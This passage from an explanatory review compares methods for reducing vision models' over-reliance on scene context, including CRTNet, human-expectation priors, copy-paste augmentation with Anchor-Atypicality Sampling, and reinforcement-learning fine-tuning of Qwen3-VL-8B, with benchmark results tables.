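A model that receives only a crop of the object cannot be misled by the rest of the scene. DenseNet received only such crops in the comparison with people, and it recognized very few of the smallest objects, even in crops from the original photographs.

Another option is to remove the context only during training. Gairola and colleagues took the 35,858 COCO training photographs that show exactly two categories of object, painted out one category and kept only the label of the other. They then fine-tuned DINOv3 on these and the remaining photographs. Its score on atypical generated scenes rose from 68.5 to 70.0, and its score on typical ones barely changed. But its score fell from 74.2 to 73.1 on atypical photographs, and from 67.2 to 65.8 on pairs that never appear together in COCO.

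The researchers' explanation is that training a model on many images of a toaster alone does not prepare it to recognize a toaster beside a giraffe. The experiment altered less than a third of the training photographs and left the backgrounds in place, so it tested only a limited removal of context.

### Weighing the object against the scene

Bomatter and colleagues kept the context but processed it separately from the object. Their model, CRTNet, receives a picture with a box around the object it has to name. One network processes a crop of the object and another processes the whole picture. Both images are resized to 224 by 224 pixels, so the crop shows the object in finer detail. CRTNet then divides the whole picture into a 7 by 7 grid. Over six layers of attention, it adds information from the most useful grid cells to its representation of the object, using each cell's position.

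CRTNet then weights its prediction from the crop by its confidence *p* in that prediction, and its prediction from the combined information by the rest:

$$y = p\,y_{\text{object}} + (1-p)\,y_{\text{object and scene}}$$

Suppose the crop alone gives "keyboard" a probability of 0.9, but including the bathroom around it lowers this to 0.2. The final probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 if *p* is 0.8, but only 0.41 if *p* is 0.3. The researchers trained the two predictions separately because otherwise the part that uses the scene would learn little whenever *p* was high.

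The table shows the percentage of objects that CRTNet and the crop-only DenseNet named correctly in the pasted objects and original photographs from the human comparison. Sizes are in degrees of visual angle.

| Size of object | Original photograph, CRTNet | Original photograph, DenseNet | Incongruent scene, CRTNet | Incongruent scene, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 50.2 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
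| 1.75 to 2.25 | 78.4 | 45.4 | 41.2 | 39.7 |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 91.5 | 67.1 | 51.1 | 55.4 |
| 7 to 9 | 92.9 | 74.9 | 66.4 | 63.5 |

CRTNet scored 18 to 37 points higher than DenseNet on original photographs and about the same in incongruent scenes. Its accuracy therefore drops much more than DenseNet's between the two conditions, even though it is the better model. CRTNet also beat CATNet, an earlier model that combines object and scene, in every condition, including by 7 to 30 points in incongruent scenes.

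The confidence weighting did not fully prevent incongruent scenes from lowering CRTNet's accuracy. The model correctly named 83.0 per cent of the largest objects when they had almost nothing around them, but only 66.4 per cent in incongruent scenes. DenseNet's accuracy also fell, from 74.9 to 63.5 per cent, so some of CRTNet's loss probably comes from the pasting or from the few background pixels inside the crop.

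Bomatter and colleagues also tested CRTNet in the simulated apartments with one of its two predictions removed. It consistently did worse without the crop-only prediction. Without the prediction that used the scene, it no longer benefited from normal surroundings, but some of the unusual placements hurt it slightly less.

### Adding human expectations

Networks usually learn about a scene from pictures that also contain the object, while people often see the scene without it, such as a road without cars. Katti, Peelen and Arun (2019), in *Machine vision benefits from human contextual expectations*, reasoned that people might therefore know more than networks about what a scene suggests by itself. They showed 11 people 650 scenes without cars or people. The participants rated how likely a car or a person was to appear in each scene and drew a box at the most likely place and size for each.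 Two halves of the group gave similar likelihood ratings, with correlations of 0.94 for cars and 0.87 for people.

The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings from blurred scenes, so they could estimate human expectations for new pictures without asking people to rate them. A simple classifier then combined the predicted ratings with a network's confidence to predict whether a picture contained a car or a person.

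| Network | Target | Accuracy alone | With human expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | car | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | person | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| AlexNet | car | 83.5 | 87.1 |
| AlexNet | person | 73.4 | 77.1 |

These results are for scene types that the participants had rated. On the full test collection, the improvement was about 1 point. Adding the predictions of networks trained on scenes with the objects covered improved accuracy by only about 0.25 points, so the human ratings seem to contain information that those networks had not learned.

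This method improves a model's use of context but also makes the model rely on it more. Katti and colleagues found that it helped by making the classifier accept weak evidence for a car where cars were likely and reject strong evidence where they were unlikely. Rejecting strong evidence removed false alarms, such as a box-like object at a bar counter that a network had taken for a car, but it would also make the classifier more likely to miss a real car parked inside a bar.

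An ideal observer would accept that trade-off in ordinary photographs, where cars rarely appear in bars. But the accuracy figures are not broken down by typical and atypical placements, so we cannot tell from them whether the method meets that standard.

### Pasting objects into other pictures

Copy-paste augmentation changes which objects and scenes appear together in training images. The software cuts an object out along its outline, pastes it into another image and adds its label. If toasters sometimes appear in fields and on beaches, a microwave becomes a less reliable sign of a toaster.

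Gairola and colleagues tested two versions. Simple Copy-Paste takes the objects from a second photograph. X-Paste draws from a large pool of real and computer-generated cut-outs and chooses the categories evenly. Both produce unusual pairs only by chance.

Their own method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), favours unusual pairs deliberately. For each training picture, it takes the category of the largest object as the anchor, *a*. It then chooses a category *j* to paste with probability

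$$P(j \mid a) \propto \pi(j)\,\exp\big(\beta A(a,j)\big) \qquad A(a,j) = \frac{1 - \text{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

NPMI measures how much more often two categories share a picture than chance predicts, so *A* runs from 0 for the most typical pairs to 1 for the least typical. Pairs that never appear together in COCO's training photographs also get 1. π(*j*) is the chance of choosing *j* before any adjustment, and is the same for every category. β sets how strongly the method favours unusual pairs. At β = 0 it has no preference, and the researchers used 3.5.

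Suppose the anchor is a toaster and the pool contains only microwaves, cars and giraffes. The table uses the invented NPMI scores from the earlier toaster example.

| Category to paste | NPMI with toaster | *A* | exp(3.5*A*) | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.39 | 0.305 | 2.9 | 6.6% |
| Car | −0.21 | 0.605 | 8.3 | 18.7% |
| Giraffe | never together | 1 | 33.1 | 74.7% |

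With β = 0, each category would have a one-in-three chance. The software scales each cut-out to a size that suits its category but places it at random. The method therefore weakens the link between an object and the objects it usually appears with, without teaching the model how objects are usually arranged.

The main experiments combined AAS with two other changes. The researchers took a model already trained with pasted objects and repeated the last part of its training with AAS and 7,805 generated scenes of atypical pairs. They then averaged the resulting weights with those of the original model. Comparing X-Paste with the full procedure therefore tests all three changes together.

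A smaller experiment tested the choice of categories by itself. The researchers kept DINOv3 unchanged and trained only a final layer, using X-Paste with or without AAS. On generated scenes, AAS raised the atypical score from 67.3 to 68.1 but lowered the typical score from 75.4 to 74.1. These differences may be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single run, but there is little evidence here that AAS alone meets the standard.

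### Large gains on generated scenes and small ones on photographs

The full procedure had its largest effect on DINOv3 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network. The table gives F1 scores on COCO photographs and averages over generated scenes with zero to four companions.

| Training | Photographs, typical | Photographs, atypical | Gap | Generated, typical | Generated, atypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
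| Standard | 79.8 | 74.3 | 5.5 | 89.7 | 67.5 | 22.2 |
| Mosaic | 71.0 | 67.0 | 4.0 | 74.7 | 68.0 | 6.7 |
| Simple Copy-Paste | 78.8 | 75.1 | 3.7 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 4.3 |
| X-Paste | 80.2 | 76.1 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 | −0.7 |
| X-Paste with AAS | 80.6 | 76.8 | 3.9 | 94.6 | 95.5 | −0.8 |

X-Paste with AAS meets the standard on both kinds of picture, since scores rose on atypical pictures and did not fall on typical ones. In the free-listing study, the model trained this way also found 97.0 per cent of the main objects when they were shown with objects they never appear with in COCO, almost as many as people found.

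X-Paste alone accounted for 22.9 points of the 23.0-point drop in the gap on generated scenes, and 1.4 points of the 1.6-point drop on photographs. When Gairola and colleagues averaged four training runs of each method, the gap on photographs was 4.2 points with X-Paste and 4.1 with AAS added.

The gap almost certainly shrank less on photographs partly because it started smaller. The remaining 3.9 points may come from small and half-hidden objects rather than over-reliance on context.

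Training with X-Paste and AAS, which removed the gap between typical and atypical generated scenes, made almost no difference on photographs from another collection, Objects365. These photographs were sorted by how often their objects appear together in the collection. After standard training, DINOv3 scored 40.1 on typical photographs and 32.2 on atypical ones. With X-Paste and AAS, it scored 40.0 and 32.3. Simple Copy-Paste did slightly better, at 41.2 and 33.7.

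The two detectors gained less. Co-DINO's best result on COCO photographs came from Simple Copy-Paste with AAS, which raised the typical score from 53.2 to 54.0 and the atypical score from 44.0 to 45.5. X-Paste with AAS improved its results on generated scenes but slightly lowered both scores on photographs.

Fine-tuning Grounding DINO with pasted objects raised both scores on COCO photographs by about 2 points. Adding AAS to X-Paste widened the gap from 5.6 to 6.0. All the fine-tuned versions scored 0.9 to 2.0 points lower than the original on Objects365. The original had learned from several datasets, so fine-tuning on COCO alone probably reduced its general ability.

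### Training scenes from the benchmark's own generator

The scenes generated for AAS training came from the same process as STRANGE-Bench, although none of them are in the benchmark. A model could therefore score better on the benchmark by learning the generator's style or the kinds of pair the benchmark contains. Gairola and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

Replacing the co-occurrence counts from COCO with counts from Objects365 throughout AAS training changed the results by at most 0.3 points. This is only limited evidence that the results don't depend on the source of the counts, because 542 of the 603 pairs allowed under the COCO counts were also allowed under the Objects365 counts.

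The generated training scenes used only 40 of COCO's 80 categories, so the researchers also tested on benchmark scenes made up entirely of the other 40. On these scenes, DINOv3's atypical score was 94.6 with X-Paste and 95.5 with AAS added, almost the same as on the full benchmark. The small benefit of AAS therefore extends to categories that the generated scenes left out.

For the last check, they took detectors trained on a quarter of COCO and tested them on the scenes redrawn with a smaller version of Stable Diffusion. In scenes with three companions, adding AAS to X-Paste reduced the gap from 2.8 to 1.8 points for Co-DINO and from 2.2 to 0.9 for Grounding DINO. There were few of these scenes, so the differences may be due to chance.

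The checks do not rule out that training on Stable Diffusion pictures of any kind may help. The second generator and the one that made X-Paste's artificial cut-outs both belong to the same family as the first. But Simple Copy-Paste, which uses only real objects, raised DINOv3's atypical score on generated scenes from 67.5 to 87.1, so most of the improvement does not require generated training pictures.

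### Rewarding correct answers about unexpected objects

Pasting objects requires their outlines and control over training, so it is hard to apply to models that learn from billions of captioned web pictures. Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned an already trained vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 600 yes-or-no questions. They made the questions the same way as those in ORIC-Bench, but from different photographs.

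They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. For each question, the model wrote eight responses with step-by-step reasoning. A response earned one point for the correct answer and one for the required format. The training procedure then compared each reward *r* with the others in its group:

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If all eight responses have the right format and six are correct, the rewards are six 2s and two 1s. The mean is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets a normalised score of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If all eight rewards are equal, the model learns almost nothing from the question.

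| Measure on ORIC-Bench | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 79.6 | 82.8 |
| Unexpected objects found | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| Expected but absent objects correctly denied | 84.7% | 89.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the model reporting fewer absent objects. The model became slightly more inclined to answer no, but this can't explain the whole gain, because it also found slightly more of the objects that were present. Asking the original model to reason step by step lowered its overall score to 78.5, so the reasoning format alone did not produce the gain.

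Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning did not lower scores on two other tests. The score rose from 87.5 to 90.5 on AMBER, which covers objects that fit their scenes and their attributes and relations, and from 69.4 to 69.8 on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and charts. The fine-tuning therefore improved scores on atypical cases without lowering them on typical ones, but it barely improved the recognition of misplaced objects. The reward depends on the answer and its format, so it does not ensure that the model bases its answer on the object.

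### Correcting CLIP's centre bias

CLIP's weakness with off-centre objects has a more specific remedy. Chew and colleagues traced the weakness to the model's final summary of the picture, and rebalancing that summary recovered some of the lost accuracy. However, this could reduce accuracy for typical placements. If the summary is a weighted average, any weight added to the edges has to come from the centre, where most photographed objects are. The remedy therefore meets the standard only if accuracy holds on centred objects as it rises on those near the edges.
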